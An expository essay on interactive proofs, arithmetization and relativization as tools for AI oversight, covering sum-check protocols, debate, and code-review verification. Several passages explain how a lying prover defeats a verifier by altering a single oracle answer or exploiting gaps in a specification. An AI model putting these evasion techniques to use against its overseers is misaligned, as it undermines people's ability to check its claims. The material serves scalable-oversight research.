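Other methods sometimes estimate a probability better than sampling does. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often each of three small language models would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) on random input. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, so the token would almost never appear in ordinary sampling.

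Some of the methods search for inputs that make the token more likely, then correct the estimate for the bias this introduces. Others fit a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolate to rare outputs. Both kinds did better than ordinary sampling, and the search methods tended to do best.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of a simple neural network to approximate the distribution of the numbers in each layer, one layer after another, without sampling. They prove that, for wide networks with random weights, this method can reach a given small error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

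These methods need access to the network's inner workings, and nobody has that kind of access to a reviewer's judgement. The reviewer could still search by looking first at code that seems suspicious, which should find any defects sooner. But Wu and Hilton point out that search-based methods will probably fail to give any estimate above zero when examples are hard to find. So after an unsuccessful search, the reviewer still doesn't know whether there are no defective cases or one.

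### Degrees of truth

A coordinate of 0.5 could also mean that the input is *half* unvalidated. Fuzzy logic would allow this, since it works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In its mainstream form, the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*. Probability is different, since the chances of x and of y do not determine the chance of "x and y".

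Arithmetization also computes a formula's value from the values of its parts. With every variable at 1/2, each bracket in "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)" gets 1/4, and the whole formula gets 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. The probability that the formula is true is 6/16, because three of the eight equally likely cases make it true. The two values differ because the rule for "or" treats the brackets as independent, although both contain x1.

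So the polynomials that verifiers usually work with, which come straight from formulas, behave more like degrees of truth than like probabilities. But they don't exactly match the standard fuzzy logics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fuzzy logic that uses multiplication for "and" defines "not x" as 1 if x is 0 and 0 otherwise, whereas arithmetization uses 1 − x. Łukasiewicz logic does use 1 − x, but its "and" is x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, which is not a polynomial.

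A more serious problem is that these degrees depend on how the formula is written. "x1 and not x1" is false whether x1 is 0 or 1, but at x1 = 1/2 the gate rules give it the value 1/4, while a plain "false" has the value 0 everywhere. Two people who agree about every possible piece of code can therefore disagree about the degrees, and even all the verdicts together would not show the reviewer who is right. A prover and verifier can avoid the disagreement by choosing one formula in advance, but then the verifier has a formula and does not need the reviewer's opinion.

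### Borderline cases

Some code filters out some dangerous characters but misses others, so its input is neither clearly validated nor clearly unvalidated. We might set x1 to 0.5 for such code, which would make (0.5, 0, 0) an actual case that the reviewer could look at.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has proposed that statements about borderline cases have "verities", or degrees of closeness to clear truth, which follow the rules of probability. Decock and Douven (2017) argue that this is plausible if verities come from the way our concepts relate to one another. On this view "x1 and not x1" gets 0, as it should. But the rules of probability do not make features independent. If "the input is unvalidated" and "the buffer is shared" each have verity 0.5, the verity of both together could be anything from 0 to 0.5, while the multilinear extension always gives 0.25.

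The reviewer's verdict may not match the polynomial either. At (0.5, 0, 0) the defect polynomial equals 0.5, halfway between "not defective" and "defective". A sensible reviewer might still call the code defective, since an attacker needs only one character that the filter misses. That verdict would be 1, and the eight original verdicts did not determine it.

The reviewers could also decide that a partial filter counts as no filter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, a speaker cannot settle a borderline case by choosing what the word means, and making such a choice departs from ordinary usage. The reviewers may still find the convention useful, but it sets x1 to 1, so the point is Boolean again and they still have no answer for 0.5.

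### Numbers such as 5 and 7

The verifier in the original protocol draws coordinates from the whole field, and there is no known interpretation of an input being unvalidated "to the value 5". If we treat the coordinates of (5,7,3) as ordinary numbers, the eight weights add up to 1 but cannot be probabilities, because they include −70 and 105.

We can try to keep the probability interpretation by using division modulo 17. Since 5 × 7 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17, 5 equals 1/7 and 7 equals 1/5. Likewise, 3 equals 1/6. So (5,7,3) is also (1/7, 1/5, 1/6), which looks like a list of probabilities. With those probabilities, the chance of a defect is 11/42, or about 26%, and 11/42 is indeed 12 modulo 17.

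However, 5 is also 3/4 modulo 17. If we replace 1/7 with 3/4, the chance of a defect becomes 2/3, which is also 12 modulo 17. The same question and answer therefore correspond to a 26% chance in one situation and a 67% chance in another. An estimate doesn't help either, because a reviewer would need the exact fraction to get 12. An estimate of 0.26 for the first probability would be right to two decimal places, but 0.26 is 4 modulo 17.

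### Why made-up answers do not help

The verifier uses only the number it gets back from its last question, not what the question means. So perhaps the reviewer could make up an answer whenever a question has no meaning.

If the answers at non-Boolean points were random, the protocol would fail even with an honest prover. In the earlier exchange, the honest prover's final claim was that p(5,7,3) = 12. A random number from 0 to 16 equals 12 one time in 17, so the verifier would nearly always reject a true count. With a prime close to 2^61, it would almost never accept one.

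For an honest prover to succeed, the answers have to come from the polynomial the prover is using, so they are tightly constrained. If (0,0,0) is not defective and (1,0,0) is, then the multilinear extension must equal 5 at (5,0,0), because its value goes up by 1 at each step along the line through these points. The reviewer would have to satisfy every such constraint at once, which means calculating the extension.

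Answers can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a reviewer judges every actual case correctly and answers 0 whenever a question makes no sense. A prover claims that there are no defective cases and sends the constant 0 in every round. Every sum check passes, since 0 + 0 = 0. At the end, the verifier asks the reviewer about a random point, and the reviewer answers 0 unless the point is one of the three defective cases. There are 17³ = 4,913 points, so the verifier accepts the false count more than 99.9% of the time.

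Testing whether the reviewer's answers form a low-degree polynomial would not help much. Aaronson and Wigderson describe such a test, due to Babai, Fortnow and Lund, which has a reasonable chance of detecting a function that differs from every low-degree polynomial at a substantial share of points. This reviewer's answers differ from the constant polynomial 0 at only three points, so the test would almost always miss the problem.

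The verifier would also have to compare the polynomial with the reviewer's verdicts on actual cases. If it picks those cases at random, and the polynomial is wrong about one case in 2^20, it needs about 3 million comparisons to have a 95% chance of finding the error, as many as it would need if it sampled without a polynomial.

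## Human judgement as an oracle that has no answers at non-Boolean points

People often write down part of a rule and leave the rest to judgement. Suppose the code reviewers keep the condition about the lock but replace the other two with one reviewer's opinion. A piece of code is now defective if the reviewer would call it risky, given whether its input is unvalidated and its buffer is shared, and it does not hold a lock. Let J(x1, x2) be 1 if the reviewer would say "risky" and 0 otherwise. The rule is then

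J(x1, x2) and not x3.

### Where the protocol stops

We can arithmetize everything in this rule except J. The polynomial is J̃(x1, x2)(1 − x3), where J̃ is the multilinear extension of the reviewer's four opinions. Suppose the reviewer considers code risky when at least one of the two features is present. The new rule then gives the same eight verdicts as the old one, so an honest prover who claims 3 defective cases sends the same messages as before. If the verifier again draws 5, 7 and 3, the last claim is that the polynomial equals 12 at (5,7,3).

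The verifier has not needed J so far. It now computes 1 − 3 = −2 and has to multiply this by J̃(5,7). The honest prover ended with the value 12, which is right if J̃(5,7) is 11, since −2 × 11 = −22, which is 12 modulo 17. The prover who falsely claimed 4 defective cases ended with the value 10, which is right if J̃(5,7) is 12. So the verifier can tell the true count from the false one only if it knows whether J̃(5,7) is 11 or 12. The reviewer has no opinion about the point (5,7), and working out J̃(5,7) by asking for opinions on all the actual cases is practical only when there are few features.

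Longer procedures use human judgement many times. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Some of the instructions are mechanical, such as keeping only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, but leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws requires an opinion on each study. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a function that anyone in the protocol can query in one step but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. If we arithmetized the whole procedure, the polynomial would contain a J̃ for every such opinion, and the verifier would need the value of each one at a non-Boolean point.

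### The relativization heuristic

A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed relativization as a test for AI safety research. In the words that Chen and colleagues quote, an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant. The argument runs as follows:

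1. In AI oversight, the verifiers are people.
2. People behave like oracles. We can ask them questions, but we can't write down a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that produces their answers.
3. An oracle has no values at non-Boolean points. If it answered there anyway, its answers would almost certainly not fit together as a polynomial.
4. A proof system that needs those values therefore fails with people, so a useful proof system has to work with any oracle.

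The last step goes further than the others justify. Human judgement is one particular oracle, and a theorem can hold for that oracle while failing for others. For example, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, note that IP = PSPACE remains true with an oracle that solves PSPACE problems. (The verifier can then ask the oracle and ignore the prover.)

The step still makes sense as a precaution. Before relying on a theorem that holds for only some oracles, we would have to show that human judgement is one of them, and nobody can describe human judgement exactly enough to do that. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for wanting results that relativize, which is that we do not know what capabilities future AI systems may have.

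The institute's researchers present the rule as a heuristic and admit that they have not defined "non-relativizing result" exactly. They would welcome an application that breaks the rule, because techniques that do not relativize are often stronger. They also limit the rule to "messy" settings, where the verifier is something like a person. Other techniques are available when an exactly specified program can do the verifying. Guan and colleagues mention earlier work that trains models to prove their own answers, for problems that already have interactive proofs.

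Passing the test is also not enough. An oracle that everyone shares can represent human intuition and its limits, but an AI system may have intuitions that people lack, and these have limits too. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore add a second oracle for the AI system, which answers some questions that the human oracle can't and replies "I don't know" to others.

### How one changed answer defeats the verifier

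Complexity theorists used relativization as a test long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof that relativizes would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so it can't settle whether P equals NP. Chang and colleagues quote the computer scientist John Hopcroft, who wrote in 1984 that nobody had yet solved a problem with conflicting results of this kind.

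Interactive proofs provided the first natural exception. Fortnow writes in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle in 1986 for which some claims that no solution exists have no interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. Three years later, Fortnow helped prove the opposite. The new proof used arithmetization, which uses the gates inside a formula, and an oracle has no gates.

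Chang and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle. Their example is whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the questions of a given length. For the code reviewers, this would be whether the number of defective cases is odd. A computer with little memory can answer this by going through the cases one at a time and storing only whether the count so far is odd. If the verifier has a formula, a prover can use the sum-check protocol to convince it of the exact count.

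Now suppose the verifier has no formula and can only ask a reviewer about actual cases. There are 40 binary features, which give 1.1 trillion cases, and the verifier can ask at most a million questions. So there must be some case w that it asks about with probability less than one in a million.

If the first reviewer finds an odd number of defective cases, a second reviewer who disagrees only about w finds an even number. An honest prover can convince the verifier, with probability above 2/3, that the first reviewer's number is odd. A lying prover can follow the same strategy when the verifier is working with the second reviewer. The conversation is the same unless the verifier asks about w, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability almost 2/3 or more. Soundness allows at most 1/3, so the verifier fails for at least one of the two reviewers.

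A random oracle has answers that are chosen by independent coin tosses and then fixed. Chang and colleagues pair oracles in this way to show that, once the questions are long enough, any given verifier is right for at most two thirds of the oracles. A proof system has to work for every length. The chance that a verifier is right at 20 suitably spaced lengths is at most (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%, and the chance that it is right at all lengths is 0. Verifiers are programs, so they can all be put in a single list, and the chance that any of them works with a random oracle is still 0.

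The lying prover's trick fails with a formula, because changing the verdict on w changes the polynomial at nearly every point of a large field.

Human judgement is not random. Fortnow warns against reading much into results about random oracles, because a problem can be designed to exploit the large amount of information they contain. In his view, a result that holds for almost all oracles is no more informative than a result that holds for one. So Chang and colleagues have not shown that a single prover can never convince a human verifier of such claims. But to build a proof system that does this, someone would have to identify and use some structure in human judgement that a random oracle lacks.

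The result also depends on how reliable the verifier must be. Chang and colleagues show that one prover is enough for all of PSPACE, with any oracle, if the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, however small the margin. The verifier asks the prover for the state of the computation at the halfway point, tosses a coin to choose a half, and repeats this until one step is left. It then checks that step, asking the oracle if needed. A false claim always has at least one false half, so the verifier has some chance of reaching an error. For a computation with 1.1 trillion steps, that chance may be only one in 1.1 trillion.

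### Checking fewer answers than the task uses

Few practical tasks involve a trillion judgements, and real provers have limited computing power. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove a similar result for computations of any size. If a computation takes t steps, each of which may be a question to a random oracle, then in general the verifier can't get by with o(t) questions, meaning a share of t that shrinks towards zero as t grows. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the proof system only has to be secure against provers with limited computing power. (Cryptographers call such a system an argument.)

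Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and the team will release it only if the reviewer would approve every one, but the reviewer would reject one of them. A lying prover can behave exactly as an honest prover would if that function were fine, which takes no more computing power than being honest. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the reviewer about that function. If the bad function is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 and the verifier asks about 100, the verifier will catch the lie 1% of the time.

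The cheating prover in the proof by Barbara and colleagues similarly runs the honest prover's program but reverses one of the oracle's answers. Chen and colleagues explain the result by saying that the output may depend on all the oracle's answers being correct, in which case the verifier has to check them all. They avoid the problem by assuming either that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial or that a small share of wrong answers can't change the output.

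Two papers from late 2026, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız) and *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai), have the oracle sign its answers instead. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The prover collects a signed answer to every question in the computation, then gives the verifier a short proof that the signatures are valid and that the output follows from the answers. The prover would have to forge a signature to change any answer. The verifier doesn't need to query the oracle, and the oracle doesn't have to be a polynomial.

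Chiesa and colleagues explain that if the oracle is a person, that person signs their own judgements, and the verifier has to trust them to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. This would be useful if several auditors needed to check the same release. But the reviewer would first have to judge all 10,000 functions, because the prover can't sign a prediction of what the reviewer would say. In AI oversight, people are usually trying to save the reviewer's time.

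A second prover can save that time, and it restores the full power of PSPACE with any oracle. We can write every problem in PSPACE as a statement of the form "there is an x1 such that for every x2 there is an x3...", followed by a formula that may contain questions to the oracle. One debater defends the statement and chooses the values of the "there is" variables, while the other attacks it and chooses the values of the "for every" variables. All their choices are 0 or 1, so the verifier ends up with an actual case and can ask the reviewer any remaining question. The defender can always win if the statement is true, and the attacker can if it is false. In the example with 10,000 functions, the attacker names the bad one and the verifier asks the reviewer about that function alone. This assumes that both debaters play optimally and that each can win only if the other loses. Guan and colleagues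 object that debate also needs one truthful AI system, whereas oversight matters most when we do not know whether we can trust any of them.

### Giving the verifier the extension

With one prover, the verifier lacks only the oracle's values at non-Boolean points. Aaronson and Wigderson proved that supplying them is enough. If a computer with polynomial memory can solve a problem by asking an oracle A, then a single prover can convince a verifier of the answer, provided that the verifier can query a low-degree extension Ã of A. In symbols,

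PSPACE^A[poly] ⊆ IP^Ã.

The protocol is Shamir's, except that in the last step the verifier queries Ã whenever it needs the oracle's value at a non-Boolean point. In the earlier example, it queries J̃(5,7) and receives 11, so it accepts the true count of 3 and rejects the false count of 4. Aaronson and Wigderson say that such a result "algebrizes", meaning that it remains true when the verifier can also query a low-degree extension of the oracle.

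Sometimes the answer to one question determines what the next question is. If we put one extension inside another, their degrees multiply, and a long chain of questions would produce an enormous degree. In their protocol for counting, Aaronson and Wigderson avoid this by giving the output of each gate its own variable. If g is a gate that asks for the reviewer's opinion on x1 and x2, they multiply the polynomial by

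xg J̃(x1, x2) + (1 − xg)(1 − J̃(x1, x2)).

When all the variables are 0 or 1, this factor is 1 if xg equals the reviewer's answer and 0 otherwise. A later gate can then use xg as an input instead of the whole expression for J̃. Each case has exactly one correct setting of the gate variables, so the new variables do not change the count.

The "[poly]" in the theorem means that the length of each question must be polynomial in the length of the input. A computer with limited memory can still run for an exponentially long time, so it could write an exponentially long question if the question did not count towards its memory. The verifier would not have time to write such a question, so the comparison would be unfair. The restriction matters little for human judgement, since a reviewer could not read an exponentially long question either.

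In the theorem, only the verifier can query Ã. Aaronson and Wigderson do not know how to prove IP = PSPACE when both sides can. The problem could then include yes/no questions about the digits of Ã's values, and the answers to those questions would need their own extension. Fortnow had already constructed an oracle that both sides can query and for which IP = PSPACE holds. He extends a set of answers, writes the extension's values as bits, extends those bits, and repeats the process without end.

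Fortnow can start from any set of answers, even one that no computer could work out. So the verifier can handle an extremely hard question, as long as a trusted source gives it the values of the extension. Human judgement has no such source. Without a formula, working out even one of those values usually requires all the reviewer's answers.

### Could we use the brain's own circuit?

Someone might object that a reviewer only looks like an oracle. The brain is a physical system, and if a computer could simulate it, some circuit would give the same answers as the reviewer. We could then arithmetize that circuit gate by gate.

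Brown-Cohen and Irving use a related argument for another purpose. Their debate protocols require an AI system to break its work into steps that people can judge. They answer the objection that this is impossible for some work by citing the extended Church–Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. Since human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations, the version that people can judge should be at most polynomially longer. They accept that this may still be far too long. If the length grew as the cube, for example, 10,000 steps for the AI system would become a trillion steps for people.

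A complete table of answers guarantees that an extension exists, but the extension may have no short description. If the thesis is true and a reviewer reaches each verdict in a reasonable time, there should also be a circuit whose size is polynomial in the length of the question. But arithmetization requires a circuit that is written down, and nobody has written one for a human reviewer, so knowing that the circuit exists does not let the verifier determine whether J̃(5,7) is 11 or 12.

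A prover might offer a circuit and claim that it matches the reviewer. The verifier could arithmetize this circuit and use it in the last step, but it would also have to check that the circuit agrees with the reviewer on every case that matters, because the prover could have changed a single answer.

Suppose neuroscientists produced an exact circuit for a reviewer. The sum-check protocol would then work, and a prover could show that the reviewer would call exactly three cases defective. But the proof would be about the reviewer's answers, which could be wrong. If the reviewer has never heard of a kind of attack, the circuit will make the same mistakes as the reviewer, and the verifier will accept a correct proof that the reviewer would approve vulnerable code.

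The circuit would also need inputs for everything else that affects the reviewer's answer, such as the wording of the question, what the reviewer had just read, and how tired they were. If the prover could choose these inputs, it could prove that some explanation would persuade the reviewer to approve the code. That proof could be correct even if the only explanation that worked was misleading.

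## Code review: the part that can be made into a polynomial and the part that cannot

Nobody has written down a circuit for a code reviewer, but we can turn the code under review into a circuit. Some of a reviewer's questions are only about what the code does, and these can become polynomials, but questions about what people want from the code cannot.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a change that raises both kinds of question. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user pointed out that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram. A programmer then submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the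 project's maintainers can merge or reject.

A reviewer might ask three questions about it, which we can sort by the four requirements:

| Question | Complete encoding? | Determinate answers? | Short formula? | Who can evaluate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did pyreverse draw this diagram from this file? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the rules of the computer | The verifier |
| Does any file of n bits make it crash within a set time? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the program's circuit | The verifier |
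| Does the change do what the maintainers want? | Doubtful | Not always | None known | Nobody |

### Checking a single run

The reviewer can usually answer the first question by running the program. If the run is very long, checking a proof can be cheaper. Suppose we write the run as a circuit in layers, where each gate takes its two inputs from the layer below and outputs 1 unless both of them are 1. (We can build any circuit from gates of this kind.)

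For one particular input, every gate has one value. The values in a layer form a complete table, with an entry for each gate instead of an entry for each possible input, and the prover knows the whole table once it has run the program. Let V be the multilinear extension of one layer's table and U that of the layer below. If we number the gates in binary, then

V(z) = Σ W(z, a, b) × (1 − U(a)U(b)).

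The sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b in the lower layer. W is the multilinear extension of the wiring table, which is 1 where gate z takes its inputs from a and b and 0 everywhere else.

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum based a protocol on this equation. The verifier starts with a claim about the output. The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about V at one point to claims about U at two points, which the prover and verifier then merge into one. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input. The verifier has the input, so it can compute the last value itself.

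In a layer of a million gates, each gate's number has 20 bits, so a pair of gates takes 40 bits and the sum-check protocol takes 40 rounds. There are about a trillion pairs, but at most a million feed a gate in the layer above, and the prover can skip the rest. The verifier also needs the value of W at a random point. Computers apply the same few rules at every step, so the wiring usually follows a regular pattern with a short formula.

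The verifier's work grows with the number of layers, so this protocol saves little on a long run in which each step depends on the one before. In other systems, known as SNARKs, the prover sends one short proof that is quick to check however long the run was. SNARKs are secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues note that these systems are already widely used.

### Claiming that no input causes a fault

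A proof about one run covers only that run's input. To show that no n-bit input triggers a fault, the prover can claim that the number of bad inputs is 0. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) uses the same step for any claim that something does not exist, provided that an example would be easy to recognize.

First we need a circuit that outputs 1 when the fault occurs. We fix the input length and a maximum number of steps, because no method can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Then we copy the body of each loop as many times as it could run and replace operations on numbers with gates on bits.

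Take a function that adds two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 3, and stores the result in two bits. The fault is an overflow, which occurs when the sum is 4 or more and doesn't fit. Let a1 and a0 be the high and low bits of a, and b1 and b0 those of b. The low bits produce a carry, c = a0b0, and the sum overflows when at least two of a1, b1 and c are 1. A polynomial for this is

f = a1b1 + a1c + b1c − 2a1b1c.

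The polynomial is multilinear in the four input bits, so its value at the midpoint is the share of inputs that overflow. Six of the 16 inputs do, including 2 + 2 and 1 + 3, so the value is 3/8.

Now suppose a programmer fixes the overflow by rejecting any input in which a or b is 2 or more. The fault then requires a1 and b1 to be 0 as well, and the polynomial becomes

q = f(1 − a1)(1 − b1).

The polynomial q is 0 at all 16 Boolean points, so the claim of no bad inputs is true. But at a1 = 2, a0 = 3, b1 = 3 and b0 = 2, q equals −72, which is 13 modulo 17, so the verifier can't confirm the claim by checking that q is 0 at a random point and has to use the sum-check protocol. The field must again be larger than the largest possible count, which is 16 here, so a field of size 17 is just large enough.

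In a larger circuit, one gate's output can feed several others, and the degree can double with every layer. The usual remedy is to give each gate's output its own variable, as Aaronson and Wigderson did for questions to an oracle. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, spell out the standard version. For a gate with inputs x and y and output z, "z equals (x or y)" becomes three short conditions, or clauses:

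- not x, or z
- not y, or z
- x, or y, or not z

As before, the new variables do not change the number of solutions. In the product of all the clauses' polynomials, a variable's exponent is at most the number of clauses that contain it. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) calculate in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* that the verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of variables and clauses.

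### The honest prover's cost

The prover has a much harder job, because the standard method goes through every setting of the variables. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 inputs, and going through them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Giving each gate its own variable adds still more settings.

Few computer scientists believe that randomized polynomial-time programs can solve every problem in NP. Yet they could if a polynomial-time prover were able to convince a verifier whenever a formula has no solution, as Czerner, Esparza and colleagues explain in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024).

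The running time does not have to be fully exponential, however. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to decide whether a formula with at most three variables per clause has a solution. For such formulas with n variables, the algorithms count the solutions in time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)), where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

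A faster counting algorithm does not immediately give a faster prover. Once the verifier has replaced some variables with random field elements, the prover has to compute weighted sums instead of counts. Goenka and Jhanwar show that the new algorithms can handle these sums too, if the number of clauses is at most proportional to the number of variables. For formulas with more clauses, the counting algorithms first replace the formula with simpler ones that have the same total count. The prover can't do this, because the verifier will evaluate the polynomial of the original formula. Even joining a formula to a copy of itself with "and" squares its polynomial, although the formula's value stays the same on every true/false assignment.

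None of this helps with real programs yet. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the size at which Anthropic's algorithm would begin to beat the best earlier ones. After several improvements, and with as many clauses as variables, that size was about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

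### Provers built on practical solvers

In practice, programs called solvers often settle large formulas without checking every case, so researchers have tried to build provers that do little more work than a solver. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) uses binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flow chart that tests one variable at a time and ends in 0 or 1, with identical parts drawn only once.

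We can also use the diagram to evaluate the multilinear extension. If a node tests x and its two branches have the values u and v, the node's value is (1 − x)u + xv, which we can compute for any x in the field. The amount of computation depends on the size of the diagram. The diagram for parity with 40 switches has only 79 nodes that test a variable. Other functions, including the middle bit of a product of two numbers, always need enormous diagrams.

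The verifier can't feasibly build the diagram, so it starts from the circuit and has the prover remove the squares that appear at each gate. Removing the squares of x from a polynomial p gives a straight line that agrees with p at x = 0 and x = 1. After claiming a value for that line at x = r, the prover sends p as a polynomial in x alone. The verifier checks that the line through p(0) and p(1) has the claimed value at r, then draws a new random number s and continues with a claim about p(s). This lets the verifier work with the multilinear extension without multiplying out the formula.

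Couillard and colleagues tested their program on 172 formulas containing "for every" and "there is", and it solved 96 within ten minutes each. Three existing solvers each solved between 87 and 98. Producing the proof took about 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams. On the largest version of a domino game, the verifier took about one second, while the checker for another diagram-based solver took more than 5,000, partly because it was written in Python, a slow language. The chance of accepting a false claim was below about one in 800 million.

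Most modern solvers do not use these diagrams, so Czerner and colleagues turned to resolution in their 2024 paper. Resolution derives "A or B" from the clauses "x or A" and "not x or B". If it derives an empty clause, the formula has no solution. The steps form a proof that anyone can check, but in extreme cases such proofs have taken up hundreds of terabytes.

To let the verifier follow a resolution step without reading the clauses, Czerner and colleagues had to choose an unusual extension. In their version, 0 means "true", "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. The variable x becomes 1 − x, and "not x" becomes x³ instead of x. The clauses that involve x then add up to

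(1 − x)A + x³B.

The verifier can read A from the coefficient of x and B from the coefficient of x³, and multiply them to get the polynomial for "A or B". If "not x" were x, the coefficient of x would be B − A, and the verifier could not separate A from B. Both ways of writing "not x" give the same answers at every Boolean point.

Their program handled 79 of 108 difficult formulas within 20 minutes each. The verifier checked all 79 in about one ten-thousandth of the time a conventional checker needed. But the prover used an early form of resolution from the 1960s, and modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster. The researchers concluded that their results had no practical use for solvers yet.

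*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to any resolution proof. The prover encodes the finished proof itself as multilinear polynomials, which is possible because it has the complete list of clauses. On the larger formulas tested, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional checker, and the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver.

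This protocol needs two provers that cannot communicate, or one prover whose replies to certain questions don't depend on the verifier's earlier questions. A verifier can't confirm either condition, so the researchers recommend such protocols for catching accidental errors, but not for security against an attacker. In their implementation, they also trusted the solver instead of testing that the polynomials were multilinear, which would be a poor choice if the solver were an untrusted AI system.

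The formulas were also small, with at most 250 variables. Schoolbook multiplication of two 32-bit numbers starts with 1,024 "and" gates, so if every gate has its own variable, a single multiplication exceeds that number.

### Where judgement enters

Even if a much better prover existed and proved that the new version of pyreverse never crashes on files of up to a megabyte, the maintainers would still have to decide whether to merge the change.

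They would first have to decide what pyreverse should do. The user asked for "something like" `a : String`, but Python's name for the type is `str`. Most people would probably accept `a : str`. But the default value in the example is `None`, so perhaps the diagram should also show that `a` can be `None`. Sensible maintainers could disagree about this, and the request does not settle it.

They would also have to decide whether the benefit to other users is worth the risk that the new version is slower on large projects or draws a misleading diagram for some rare kind of type hint. That depends on who uses pyreverse and how much they rely on it, which cannot be learned from the code.

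Finally, whoever maintains the code will have to read it. Two versions can give the same answer on every input, and so have the same multilinear extension, even though one is much easier to read. A formula for readability would therefore have to take the program's text as its input. We could write one that limits the length of lines and functions, but code that meets those limits can still be confusing.

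### Moving the judgement into a specification

One response is to write a formal specification, which states exactly what the program must do. The prover can then show that the program meets it on every input.

Whether the original adding function is correct depends on its specification. If the stored result must equal a + b, the function fails on six of the 16 inputs. If the result only has to equal the remainder after dividing a + b by 4, the function is correct on all 16. Programmers often want the remainder when they scramble data for fast lookup, but not when they add up a bank balance. An interactive proof could establish either result, but the maintainers would still have to say which specification they meant.

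The repaired function raises a similar problem. It never overflows, but it rejects all 12 inputs in which a or b is 2 or more, even though six of those, such as 2 + 1, would not have overflowed. The function still meets a specification that covers only overflow.

A specification can still save work, because it may be much shorter than the program and the maintainers can reuse it for later changes. But they have to read it as carefully as they would otherwise read the code, because the prover can exploit anything it leaves out.

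### When tests and reviewers disagree

Most projects use tests instead of formal specifications. A test gives the expected behaviour for a few inputs, so a computer can check for that behaviour without judgement. Benchmarks for AI coding systems show how often test results differ from what a person would decide.

The pylint change is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real open-source Python projects. An AI system receives the user's request and the old code, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes tests the system has not seen. The pylint tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the request, so a change that draws the right diagrams still fails if it has no function by that name.

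OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. OpenAI had chosen tasks that its o3 model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. Three experts had reviewed each task when OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024.

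Even when a requested fix is exactly defined, the tests may check for more than the description requests. One audited task concerns a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that solves equations of the form x^n = a modulo p. The description reports that the function misses the solution 0 when a is a multiple of p, which can be checked by arithmetic. But the original pull request also fixed two other problems, and the tests cover all three. AI systems often made the requested correction and still failed the tests.

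Tests also let through changes that maintainers would reject. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR notes that the AI systems, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to feedback as human programmers do, so the result does not show a fundamental limit on their abilities. METR also had to adjust for noise in the maintainers' own decisions, which means that the question of whether to merge a change does not have a fully determinate answer.

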